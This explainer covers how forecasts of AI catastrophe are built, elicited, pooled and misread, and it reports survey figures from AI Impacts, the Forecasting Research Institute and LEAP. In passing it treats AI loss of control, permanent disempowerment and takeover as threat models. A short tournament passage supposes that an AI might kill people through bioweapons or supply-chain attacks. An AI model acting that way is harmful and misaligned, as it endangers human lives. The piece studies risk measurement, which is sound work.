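# Forecasts of When an AI Catastrophe Might Happen, and Their Use in Decisions and Bets

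## What is a forecast of when an AI catastrophe will happen?

A forecast of when an AI catastrophe will happen gives the probability that AI will have caused a specified kind of disaster by each of several dates. AI researchers, professional forecasters and users of prediction websites all make such forecasts. Other people use them to decide what to research, how much a government should spend on precautions, or whether to take a bet. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the possible disasters by cause. People may deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance by designing a pathogen. An AI system may pursue goals its makers never intended. Or harm may build up from the way AI spreads through economies and political systems, with nobody in particular to blame.

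### From a year to a curve

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes an ideal forecast of when an event will happen as a cumulative distribution function rather than a single year. For every date t, the function gives the probability F(t) that the event has happened by t. In practice, people give only a few points on this curve. A fixed-year question asks for the probability that the event happens by a given date. A fixed-probability question asks for the date by which the event reaches a given probability, such as 10%.

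F(t) is the cumulative probability. It can rise or stay level but never fall, since anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2060. Three other quantities follow from it:

- The survival probability, 1 − F(t), is the chance that the event has not happened by t.
- The yearly probability, F(t) − F(t−1), is the chance, as seen from today, that the event falls in year t. Statisticians who treat time as continuous work with a density, the slope of F.
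- The hazard rate, [F(t) − F(t−1)] / [1 − F(t−1)], is the chance that the event falls in year t if it has not happened before.

The yearly probability is easily confused with the hazard rate. A newborn has only a small chance of dying at 103 (the yearly probability), because few people live that long, but anyone who reaches 103 has a high chance of dying that year (the hazard rate).

Now take an imaginary forecaster who, at the start of 2027, gives an AI catastrophe a 2% chance by the end of 2030, 10% by the end of 2040, 20% by the end of 2060 and 25% of ever happening. If F runs in straight lines between the dates, her forecast looks like this:

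| Period | F at the end | Survival at the end | Probability per year | Hazard rate, first to last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 2% | 98% | 0.5% | 0.50% to 0.51% |
| 2031–2040 | 10% | 90% | 0.8% | 0.82% to 0.88% |
| 2041–2060 | 20% | 80% | 0.5% | 0.56% to 0.62% |
| After 2060 | 25% in the limit | 75% in the limit | falls towards zero | falls towards zero |

Each year from 2041 to 2060 has the same probability of catastrophe, half a percentage point, but the hazard rate rises slowly. The hazard rate for a year is that half-point divided by the probability that no catastrophe has happened before then, which shrinks every year.

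### The missing median

The median date is the date at which F reaches 50%. Most timing questions have one because the event is almost certain to happen eventually. Everybody dies at some age, and nearly every bridge under construction opens in some year. An AI catastrophe, however, may never happen. The imaginary forecaster's curve levels off at 25%, so if she is asked for the year by which a catastrophe is as likely as not, the correct answer is that there is no such year.

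She can still give a median date for the catastrophe, assuming it happens. She divides F(t) by its ceiling of 25%, so that the curve climbs to 100%, and finds the year when the result reaches 50%. This happens when F(t) reaches 12.5%. F(t) is 10% in 2040 and rises by half a percentage point a year after that, so the median date is 2045.

Her conditional median is therefore 2045. A reader who drops the "if it happens" will think she puts the chance of catastrophe by 2045 at one in two, when she puts it at one in eight. The forecasting site Metaculus has published a question in this conditional form, which begins *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019) and then asks for the date. The answers don't show how likely forecasters think a catastrophe is.

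Other percentiles work like the median. The 10th percentile is the date at which F reaches 10%, which for this forecaster is 2040. Her 20th percentile is 2060, and she has none above the 25th. The mode is the single most likely year, but even that year can be very unlikely. Here the years from 2031 to 2040 tie for the mode, at 0.8% each.

The mean date is the least useful summary. Her forecast includes a 75% chance of "never", so it has no finite mean. Even the conditional mean depends heavily on the latest dates, which she has thought about least. If the last five percentage points of probability fall around 2080 on average, her conditional mean is about 2050; if they fall around 2300, it is about 2094. The conditional median is 2045 in both cases.

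The 75% includes futures in which people build very capable AI and keep it under control, futures in which they never build it, and futures in which something else destroys humanity first. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) points out that humanity will go extinct at some point whatever anyone does, if only because of the eventual heat death of the universe. F therefore climbs to 100% for extinction from any cause, and what matters is whether extinction comes early, but F can stop well short of 100% for a catastrophe that AI causes.

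A ceiling below 100%, such as "25% ever", also implies that the danger eventually dies away, perhaps because humanity gets through a risky period and comes out safer. If the hazard rate instead stayed at just 0.1% a year, F would pass 50% in a little under 700 years and keep rising towards 100%. So a forecaster who expects a small risk every year for as long as there are people does have a median date, though it may be centuries away.

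### What counts as a catastrophe

A forecast curve needs a defined event, but people use the word "catastrophe" loosely. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* has a "catastrophic" level that starts at one million deaths. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at roughly a tenth of the world's population, but they count people affected, so an economic collapse could meet it without mass death. The scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* acknowledges that global catastrophic risks "lack a single crisp definition".

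People who run forecasting exercises have to define the catastrophe, because participants need to know what their number refers to. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, explained that the institute's 2022 tournament had separate questions for extinction and mass death (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) keeps the mass-death threshold and adds a far lower one. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked worried and sceptical forecasters about a narrow kind of existential catastrophe. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) used wording that includes loss of control in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

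| Event | What has to happen | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Humanity dies out | Rodriguez and Harris |
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | Humanity dies out; or, from some date before 2100, world output stays under $1 trillion a year, or population under one million, for at least a million years | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| Extinction or disempowerment | Humanity dies out or suffers "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Grace and colleagues (2024) |
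| Mass death | Within some five-year period, more than a tenth of those living when it began die | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Major harm event | At least 50 people die, or damage reaches $100 billion | Forecasting Research Institute |

"Catastrophe" with no further label will mean the mass-death event in what follows, unless a source sets its own threshold.

These events can't all be ranked on a single scale from small to large. An engineered plague that killed 15% of humanity, after which the survivors rebuilt, would be a catastrophe but not an existential one. A takeover in which AI systems ran the world permanently and everyone lived comfortably might count as permanent disempowerment, with no deaths. When one event includes another, its probability must be at least as high, so a forecaster can't consistently give extinction a higher probability than "extinction or disempowerment"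 by the same date.

These events also differ in how soon anyone could know they had happened. A count of deaths can settle the mass-death question within five years. It is harder to establish that a loss is permanent. Greaves imagines an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover that looks certain to last, and points out that an observer shortly afterwards could not be sure it would. If "existential catastrophe" means that most of the future's value really is lost, that observer could not yet say whether one had occurred. Rosenberg and colleagues use a definition with precise million-year clauses, but nobody could check those clauses in time to score a forecast.

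### Why the arrival of AGI is a different event

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Surveys often use a stricter standard. Grace and colleagues (2024) define "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and tell respondents to think of feasibility rather than adoption. Machines could therefore meet this definition in a laboratory without anyone losing a job or being harmed.

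Extinction and mass death are defined by how many people are alive. AGI might arrive without causing either, and terrorists using a specialised biological AI model might cause mass death before AGI exists. A major harm event depends even less on AGI, since a fault in the software that runs a power grid could be enough to cause one.

Disempowerment comes closest, because AI would presumably have to be very capable to displace humanity. But disempowerment is not the same as disaster. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants by what year, "if ever", AI would have displaced humans as the main force that determines the future, and added that not everyone would consider this bad.

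The two kinds of curve also tend to have different shapes. Someone who is nearly sure that AGI will come one day has a median date for it, but may have no median date for catastrophe. Using their AGI date as a forecast of catastrophe would be a mistake.

### Why a bare "p(doom)" is incomplete

In conversation, people often reduce all of this to one number, their "p(doom)". Isaac King objects to this habit in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) because the number may refer to AI killing everyone within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after AGI arrives, or shortly after superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives. These could have very different probabilities.

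A comment under King's essay illustrates the confusion. Alice says 90%, meaning disempowerment, while Bob says 5%, meaning that AI kills everyone. Both think disempowerment very likely and neither worries much about extinction, so they agree on nearly everything, yet Alice concludes that Bob thinks the danger is small. A contributor to the online discussion *Taboo P(doom)* describes two people who give the same number but would probably want different policies, because one means humans "being stripped for their atoms" and the other means a slow loss of control in which no one dies.

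The date in a forecast matters as much as the event. Rosenberg and colleagues found that worried and sceptical participants disagreed widely about existential catastrophe by 2100, but much less when the question covered a thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes.

A forecast's conditions are easy to miss because they often appear in a preamble. Grace and colleagues (2024) asked how good or bad the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence would be, assuming it will exist at some point. A respondent who gives extremely bad outcomes a 20% chance on that assumption, but sees only a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist, is implying a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes from them. When Grace and colleagues asked when the machines would arrive, they told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". This excludes futures in which a catastrophe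 stops research first.

A usable forecast includes an event, a date and any conditions. An example is "a 10% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period ending by 2040, whatever happens to AI progress before then". This wording is clumsy, but people who disagree about the forecast will be disagreeing about the same claim.

### Expected value

People most often turn a probability into a decision by calculating expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose an AI accident costing $100 billion has a 2% chance of happening by 2030, and that otherwise nothing is lost. The expected loss is 0.02 × $100 billion + 0.98 × $0, or $2 billion. A safety programme that cuts the chance to 1.5% lowers the expected loss to $1.5 billion. It saves $500 million in expectation, so at a price of $300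 million it is worth buying for anyone who goes by expected value alone. The actual loss will be either $100 billion or nothing, and the $2 billion is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities.

The same calculation explains why small probabilities of extinction get so much attention. Greaves writes that, plausibly, the stakes are so large that even a tiny reduction in the probability of extinction has very high expected value. How to value extinction is disputed, and some philosophers doubt that it would be bad on balance.

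Dates affect the sum through F. The imaginary forecaster assigns 6 of her 25 percentage points to a catastrophe by the end of 2035. If her society needs until then to put a safeguard in place, the safeguard can reduce only the other 19.

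## How do researchers elicit and combine such forecasts?

Researchers usually ask each person for a few points on the curve F, fill in the rest with a formula, and merge many people's curves into one. Their choices in these steps can move a date by decades or make a probability several times larger.

### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and its academic partners asked AI researchers very similar questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents and the 2023 survey had 2,778, about 15% of the people contacted. The latest survey records what researchers expected in October 2023, but in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) still used it as their benchmark for expert opinion when they polled the audience of a Harvard book talk in March 2026.

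In 2023 Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half of their respondents to fixed-probability questions and half to fixed-year questions. The first group gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The second group gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that outperform people at every task, the last horizon was 40 years, an old mistake that the researchers kept so that the surveys would stay comparable. Either format gives three points on a person's F.

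The researchers then fitted a gamma curve to each person's points. A gamma curve starts at zero and climbs towards 100%, and two numbers fix it: one sets its shape, and the other, the scale θ, stretches it along the time axis. A computer looks for the pair that brings the curve closest to the three answers. When the shape number is 2, for example, the formula is

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) e^(−t/θ)

A respondent might give a milestone a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 17 and 90% within 39. With θ = 10 years, the formula closely matches these answers, giving 9.0%, 50.7% and 90.1%. It also gives a 0.5% chance within the first year and 99% within 66 years. These two figures come from the choice of a gamma curve, not from the respondent. Another family of curves could pass near the same three points but give quite different chances for very early and very late dates.

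A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it can't represent a chance that the event never happens. Some respondents in 2023 typed "never" or "infinity", and the researchers replaced these answers with 100 million years. This distorts the results little when nearly everyone expects the milestone eventually, but it would badly distort a forecast of catastrophe. The imaginary forecaster of the previous section gave 2% by the end of 2030, 10% by 2040 and 20% by 2060, with a ceiling of 25%. A gamma curve with shape 1 gives 2.6%, 8.8% and 20% for those dates, which is fairly close to her answers, but it then rises past her ceiling and reaches 50% in the 2130s.

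In 2023, 196 participants gave probabilities that fell as the dates got later. The researchers discarded those answers, because the chance that an event has happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later.

On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, people can draw the whole curve. For a question about a date, a user shapes a distribution over a range of years and may leave some probability beyond the end of the range. Researchers then don't have to guess a curve from three points. But the user has to think about the far tail, about which most people have few opinions, and probability left beyond the last year may mean either "later" or "never".

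### The same question in two formats

Fixed-year questions produce later dates than fixed-probability questions, although consistent respondents would give points on the same curve in both formats. Grace and colleagues found effects of format in every prediction question of the 2016 survey and in their pilot studies. They also ran a regression on the logarithm of each person's median number of years until high-level machine intelligence, controlling for region, seniority, citations and gender. The fixed-probability format lowered this logarithm by 0.34, which is equivalent to multiplying the number of years by e^(−0.34), or about 0.71. A forecast of 40 years would become one of about 28.

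The gap was wider in 2023. The chance of high-level machine intelligence reached 50% after 17 years in the pooled forecast from fixed-probability answers, and after 34 years in the one from fixed-year answers. Respondents were randomly assigned to a format, so it is unlikely that one group happened to contain more optimists. Grace and colleagues did not know which format was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally and arrived at 2047. That date was 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's, a smaller difference than the 17 years between formats.

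Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches more generally in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, using simulated data and 1,147 people who completed five surveys. A quantile question, like the fixed-probability format, names a probability and asks for the value. In the simulations, the researchers could use answers to quantile questions to recover the parameters that defined each forecaster's skill, which helps in identifying good forecasters. The study doesn't show whether 17 or 34 years was the better answer about AI.

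### Every task or every occupation

Wording made an even bigger difference. Some respondents were asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every job better and more cheaply than human workers. High-level machine intelligence is very close to this, but its definition refers to every task instead of every job. The forecast dates for the two were far apart in all the surveys, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

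| Survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap but offered several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents might also have associated occupations with physical work, or have given the date when employers would adopt the machines, though the question asked only about feasibility. And respondents had to consider particular occupations, including truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher, before the question about all occupations, and this may have made automation seem harder.

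The 2016 results give this last explanation some support. North American respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task in 74 years, but expected the automation of AI research to take about 124 years. Asian respondents gave figures of 30 and 109 years. AI research is made up of tasks, so it must be automated by the time all tasks are. Because the contradiction appears with a single named job, how people read the word "all" can't be its only cause.

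### The extinction questions

The 2023 survey also included a question about the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Each respondent saw one of three wordings and typed in a single probability.

| Wording | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it (no date) | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
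| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it (no date) | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The 100-year deadline left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by only 1.8 percentage points. Taken at face value, the two means imply that 89% of the probability (14.4 divided by 16.2) falls within the first century. This is reasonable, because someone who expects very capable machines by the 2040s may think that humanity will either lose control of them within a few decades or learn to live with them safely. The cumulative probability would then barely rise after 2123.

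But the respondents may have paid little attention to the deadline. A person who feels that extinction is unlikely but worth worrying about might write 5% whatever the period. Rounding would also hide small adjustments, since someone whose belief moves from 5% to 4.5% will probably write 5% both times. Different people answered the two versions, so researchers can't compare one person's answers to see which explanation is right. The fall in the mean is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could also be sampling noise.

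Asking the same people about 2030, 2050 and 2100 would be more informative. Someone who answered 5% for all three would be claiming that all the danger comes before 2030, and few would stand by that once they noticed it. The survey estimates the probability of extinction within a century but can't show how that probability is spread over the century, which people need to know when deciding whether a safeguard that takes 20 years to build would be ready in time.

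Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control of AI can't be more probable than extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, because losing control is only one possible cause. Yet the question about control got the higher median answer, as it had in 2022. The 3.2-point gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to picture.

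Respondents also divided a total probability of 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was only 9%, even though the question told them to assume such machines would exist. Some may have thought that disempowerment could be comfortable enough not to count as extremely bad. The format may also have affected the answers, since giving one outcome a higher probability left less for the others.

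### Very small probabilities

Many sceptics would put the chance of an AI catastrophe far below 1%, which is hard to express on ordinary questionnaires. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a survey of 170 experts in 2012 and 2013 that asked how likely high-level machine intelligence was to lead to an existential catastrophe. Experts could answer only in steps of one percentage point, so an expert who believed the chance was 1 in 1,000 had to choose between 0%, which means impossible, and 1%, which is ten times their estimate.

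Kestin and Soares adapted the 2023 extinction question but offered seven answer ranges, the lowest being "under 5%". For numerical analysis, they counted every answer in that range as 2.5%. This hardly mattered with their audience, whose median answer before the talk was between 40% and 60%. In a sceptical audience, if somebody thought the chance was one in a million, the average would include their estimate at 25,000 times its actual value.

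Errors in small probabilities also tend to push averages upwards. A person who means 0.1% can easily overshoot by 20 percentage points but can't undershoot by more than 0.1. If 95 people answer 0.1% and five answer 50% through carelessness or confusion, the mean is 2.6%, even though nobody holds that view.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it surveyed members of the public alongside its 2022 tournament. In a sample of 912 college graduates, the median probability given for AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 2%. The institute then showed people from the same sample example probabilities, such as the lifetime risk of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn becomes a US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. For a world population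 of eight billion, that reduces the expected deaths from 160 million to about 270.

Neither figure is a very reliable measure of what these people believed. People tend to answer between 1 and 99 when asked for a percentage, and to give very low odds after seeing a list of very rare events. Because the institute changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, it is unclear how much each change affected the answers. A cleaner experiment would show everyone the same examples and vary only the scale.

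It is also unclear how far the result applies to experts. Grace and colleagues suggest that quantitative training might protect AI researchers somewhat, and note that those who had thought more about the risks gave higher numbers. But even a much weaker effect could matter. If changing the format lowered experts' answers by a factor of 100, a 5% chance would become 1 in 2,000.

*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute's plan for follow-ups to the tournament, lists finding and validating better ways to elicit low probabilities among its aims. One promising approach is to ask for comparisons. A person who can't say whether a risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million may still be able to say whether it is more or less likely than an event whose probability is known, and a series of such judgements narrows the range.

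### A vote share reported as a probability

People can still misreport the answer to a carefully worded question. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects regular forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. No statistic can settle which description fits best, so the institute planned a panel vote for December 2030 and asked members to predict what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario.

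The first version of the institute's announcement presented these predictions as probabilities, reporting that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. Readers raised two objections. First, the panel would choose the scenario closest to reality, and a scenario could be the closest without every part of its description coming true. Second, and more seriously, the 23% was a predicted share of the panel's vote, which is different from a probability, just as expecting a candidate to get 55% of the vote is different from giving them a 55% chance of winning.

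Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another sees a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that the whole panel chooses it, and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both expect an average vote share of 23%, even though the first is sure that "rapid" will lose and the second thinks it could win unanimously. Researchers therefore can't convert the predicted share into a probability without asking further questions.

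In November 2025 the institute corrected the report and the announcement. Both now say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid" as the closest match. The data had not changed, but anyone who quoted the original sentence repeated a forecast the experts had not made.

### Pooling probabilities

Researchers can combine survey answers by taking their median or arithmetic mean. Suppose Asha, Ben and Carla put the probability of an AI catastrophe within the next 100 years at 1%, 5% and 40%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the answers, 46%, divided by three, or about 15.3%.

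A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, first converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). Asha's odds are 1/99, Ben's 1/19 and Carla's 2/3. Their product is 0.000354, the cube root of that is 0.071, and converting back to a probability with o/(1 + o), where o is the combined odds, gives 6.6%. The rule uses odds because a geometric mean of the raw probabilities would give 5.8% for a catastrophe and 82.6% for no catastrophe, which don't add up to 100%.

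The rules respond very differently when one person changes their mind:

| Forecasts | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 40% | 5% | 15.3% | 6.6% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 40% | 5% | 15.0% | 1.5% |
| 1%, 5%, 80% | 5% | 28.7% | 11.4% |

When Asha drops from 1% to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean barely moves, while the geometric mean falls by more than three-quarters. If she said 0%, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the other two said. The difficulty of eliciting tiny probabilities therefore affects the geometric mean most. When Carla doubles her forecast, the arithmetic mean nearly doubles. Neither change affects the median, which is useful if the changes were typing errors but loses information if Asha or Carla had learned something.

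The arithmetic mean is easiest to justify for someone who thinks that one of the three forecasters is right but has no idea which. Giving 1%, 5% and 40% a one-third chance each produces an overall probability of 15.3%. The mean also suits expected-value calculations, because the expected loss it gives is the average of the expected losses the three forecasters would calculate separately.

One argument for the geometric mean is that it gives the same result whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are pooled. If a discovery doubles everyone's odds of catastrophe, the geometric mean becomes 12.4% either way. The arithmetic mean becomes 22.9% if the three update first and 26.6% if their forecasts are pooled first. This dependence on order is a minor weakness, though it doesn't show that the arithmetic mean is less accurate.

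The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the median of its tournament participants' forecasts was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts. Those forecasts were on near-term questions whose answers are now known, so the median may not be the best way to combine forecasts of a rare catastrophe decades away.

The rule for combining forecasts can matter more than gathering more of them. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) compares superhuman AI with earlier cases and analogies, such as corporations and the effects of human intelligence. Depending on how one combines and interprets these, the starting estimate for human extinction caused by AGI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Even the means of these estimates range from about 0.03% to 4%. The choice of average also matters for the AI Impacts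 extinction question, where the same 1,321 answers give 5% or 16%. Either figure can be a fair report if the writer says which average it is.

### Pooling dates

A researcher who combines whole curves must also choose whether to average the probabilities at each date or the dates at each probability. Suppose that Asha's, Ben's and Carla's probabilities rise at a constant rate over the century. Asha's reaches 1% after 100 years, Ben's after 20 and Carla's after two and a half, so the average date for a 1% chance is nearly 41 years away. If the researcher averages the probabilities instead, the pooled curve rises by 0.153 percentage points a year and passes 1% after about six and a half years, 34 years sooner.

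Averaging dates doesn't work at the 10% level, because only Carla reaches 10% within the century, after 25 years. If the researcher leaves out Asha and Ben, who have no date, the "average" is simply the date of Carla, the most worried of the three. The curve of averaged probabilities reaches 10% after 65 years.

Müller and Bostrom left out "never" answers when they averaged dates for high-level machine intelligence. Of their 170 respondents, 28 said the probability would never reach 90%, so the published median for that level, 2075, is the middle of the other 142 dates. If they had placed "never" after every date, the median would have been the 85th date, about 60% of the way through the list and so probably later. The distortion is modest because most respondents expected the milestone eventually. Leaving out "never" answers would ruin a forecast of a catastrophe that most people expect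 never to happen, because it would discard most of the answers.

A few extreme answers can also shift the mean date a lot. In the same survey, the median answer for a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so outliers could only pull the mean later. One person switching from 2040 to 5000 would move it by about 18 years. Adding respondents may not fix this. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) found that the errors in experts' single-number forecasts have very fat tails, meaning that huge errors are fairly common. His simulations show that averages of samples from such distributions may never converge.

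The AI Impacts surveys largely avoid this problem by averaging probabilities at each date. One respondent in a thousand who answers "year 5000" can then lower the pooled probability for any date by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, also pooled probabilities but took the median at each date. They surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and asked, among other questions, when a single system could do 99% of the tasks people are paid to do. The median answer for a 50% chance was 50 years, and the mean was 106. Their pooled curve reached 50% after 56 years, close to the median answer. They had discarded answers above 5,000 years, which they interpreted as "never". Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave at least one such answer.

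### Disagreement and uncertainty

A pooled curve can be wide because forecasters disagree or because each of them is unsure, and its width alone doesn't show which. Suppose two forecasters expect AGI in 2040 and 2080 on average, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. If a researcher averages their probabilities, the variance of the pooled curve is the average of their own variances (100) plus the variance of their mean dates (400), which gives a standard deviation of about 22 years. Two forecasters who both expected 2060, each with a standard deviation of 22 years, would produce a pooled curve with the same mean and nearly the same spread. The first pair ought to discuss their reasons, since at least one of them is probably missing something, while the second pair already agree and need better evidence.

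Published summaries often give only one of these spreads. The standard deviation of 153 years that Müller and Bostrom report for the 50% date measures how far apart respondents' answers were. A respondent who answered 2040 might have been almost certain that the date would fall within a few years of it, or might have had hardly any idea. Readers would need the same person's 10% and 90% dates to tell which. Gruetzemacher and colleagues subtracted each respondent's 10% date from their 90% date and treated the result as a separate quantity to explain.

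Confidence intervals measure how far the pooled forecast might have shifted if a different sample of researchers had answered. The interval around the AI Impacts curve for high-level machine intelligence was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample, which made the estimate of average opinion more precise even though the researchers' own forecasts had not converged.

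## What do forecasters say about catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100?

The most recent large set of answers comes from LEAP, the panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by each of three dates. They answered once on the assumption that AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and once on the assumption that it progresses rapidly. The median experts' answers were:

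| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Both scenarios stop at 2030, so an expert forecasting for 2100 under the slow scenario could still expect very powerful AI in the 2040s. The institute describes the rapid forecasts as roughly five times the slow ones, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve.

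Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and push governments to adopt protective rules.

Each row assumes one scenario, so neither is an overall forecast. An expert who held both median views, and who thought the two scenarios equally likely with nothing in between, would put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 6%. One who thought rapid progress very unlikely would put it close to 2%. A newspaper that quoted either row as "what experts think" would leave out the most important assumption, which is how fast AI progresses.

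Panellists also forecast catastrophes from any cause. With rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15%, compared with 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI. The institute then calculated AI's share of each person's total, and the median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. They would probably attribute a nuclear war that began with a faulty AI warning system to AI, while another panellist might well attribute it to nuclear weapons.

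### Smaller disasters

In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's median was 35%. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

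Experts and superforecasters both said that, if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance of it by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. These are conditional dates, and they look much more alarming than the forecast behind them. Multiplying by 62% gives the experts' overall chance: about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional one reaches 81%, some time between 2035 and 2050. (The calculation combines medians from two questions, so it is approximate.)

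So superforecasters are at least as worried as experts about a deadly or very expensive accident. Their reputation as sceptics comes from an earlier group's answers to the institute's questions about mass death and extinction.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. They first forecast alone and then worked in teams, exchanging written reasons and revising their forecasts over four stages.

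Paying people for accurate forecasts about 2100 is difficult because the forecasts can't be checked for decades. For the later dates, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Participants who best predicted the others' forecasts earned the highest scores. The institute also gave prizes for good written explanations.

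Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians. The "domain experts" are the AI specialists, of whom only about 30 answered. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | Domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
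| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | Domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two groups' forecasts of catastrophe differ by a factor of 35 for 2030 but by less than a factor of six for 2100. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, about twice their figure for an AI catastrophe. But they put the risk of extinction from AI at about five times the nuclear risk.

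The teams' written arguments help explain why both groups thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe. Sceptics argued that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI system would have little reason to spend resources on killing them. They also expected people to defend themselves. Remoteness is a decent argument against extinction, but it doesn't rule out the death of a tenth of humanity, since most people don't live in remote places. Worried participants answered that an AI system might have many means available, from bioweapons to attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. It could also kill people unintentionally, for example by using up resources they need to live.

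Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of domain experts, only five people, gave a median of 3% for catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for domain experts overall. Hadshar cautions that the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small community who often discuss forecasts together. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts.

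Few participants changed their minds during four months of argument, although the institute paid people for being persuasive. One participant later complained that comment threads were a poor place to settle such complicated questions and wished there had been calls.

In 2022, specialists gave catastrophe a 12% chance by 2100 without assuming anything about progress. LEAP's experts gave it a lower chance in 2026, even assuming rapid progress. The difference can't show that experts have become less worried, because LEAP has different members, including economists and policy researchers.

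### A lower bar for catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, run in three rounds from September to November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each kind they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years.

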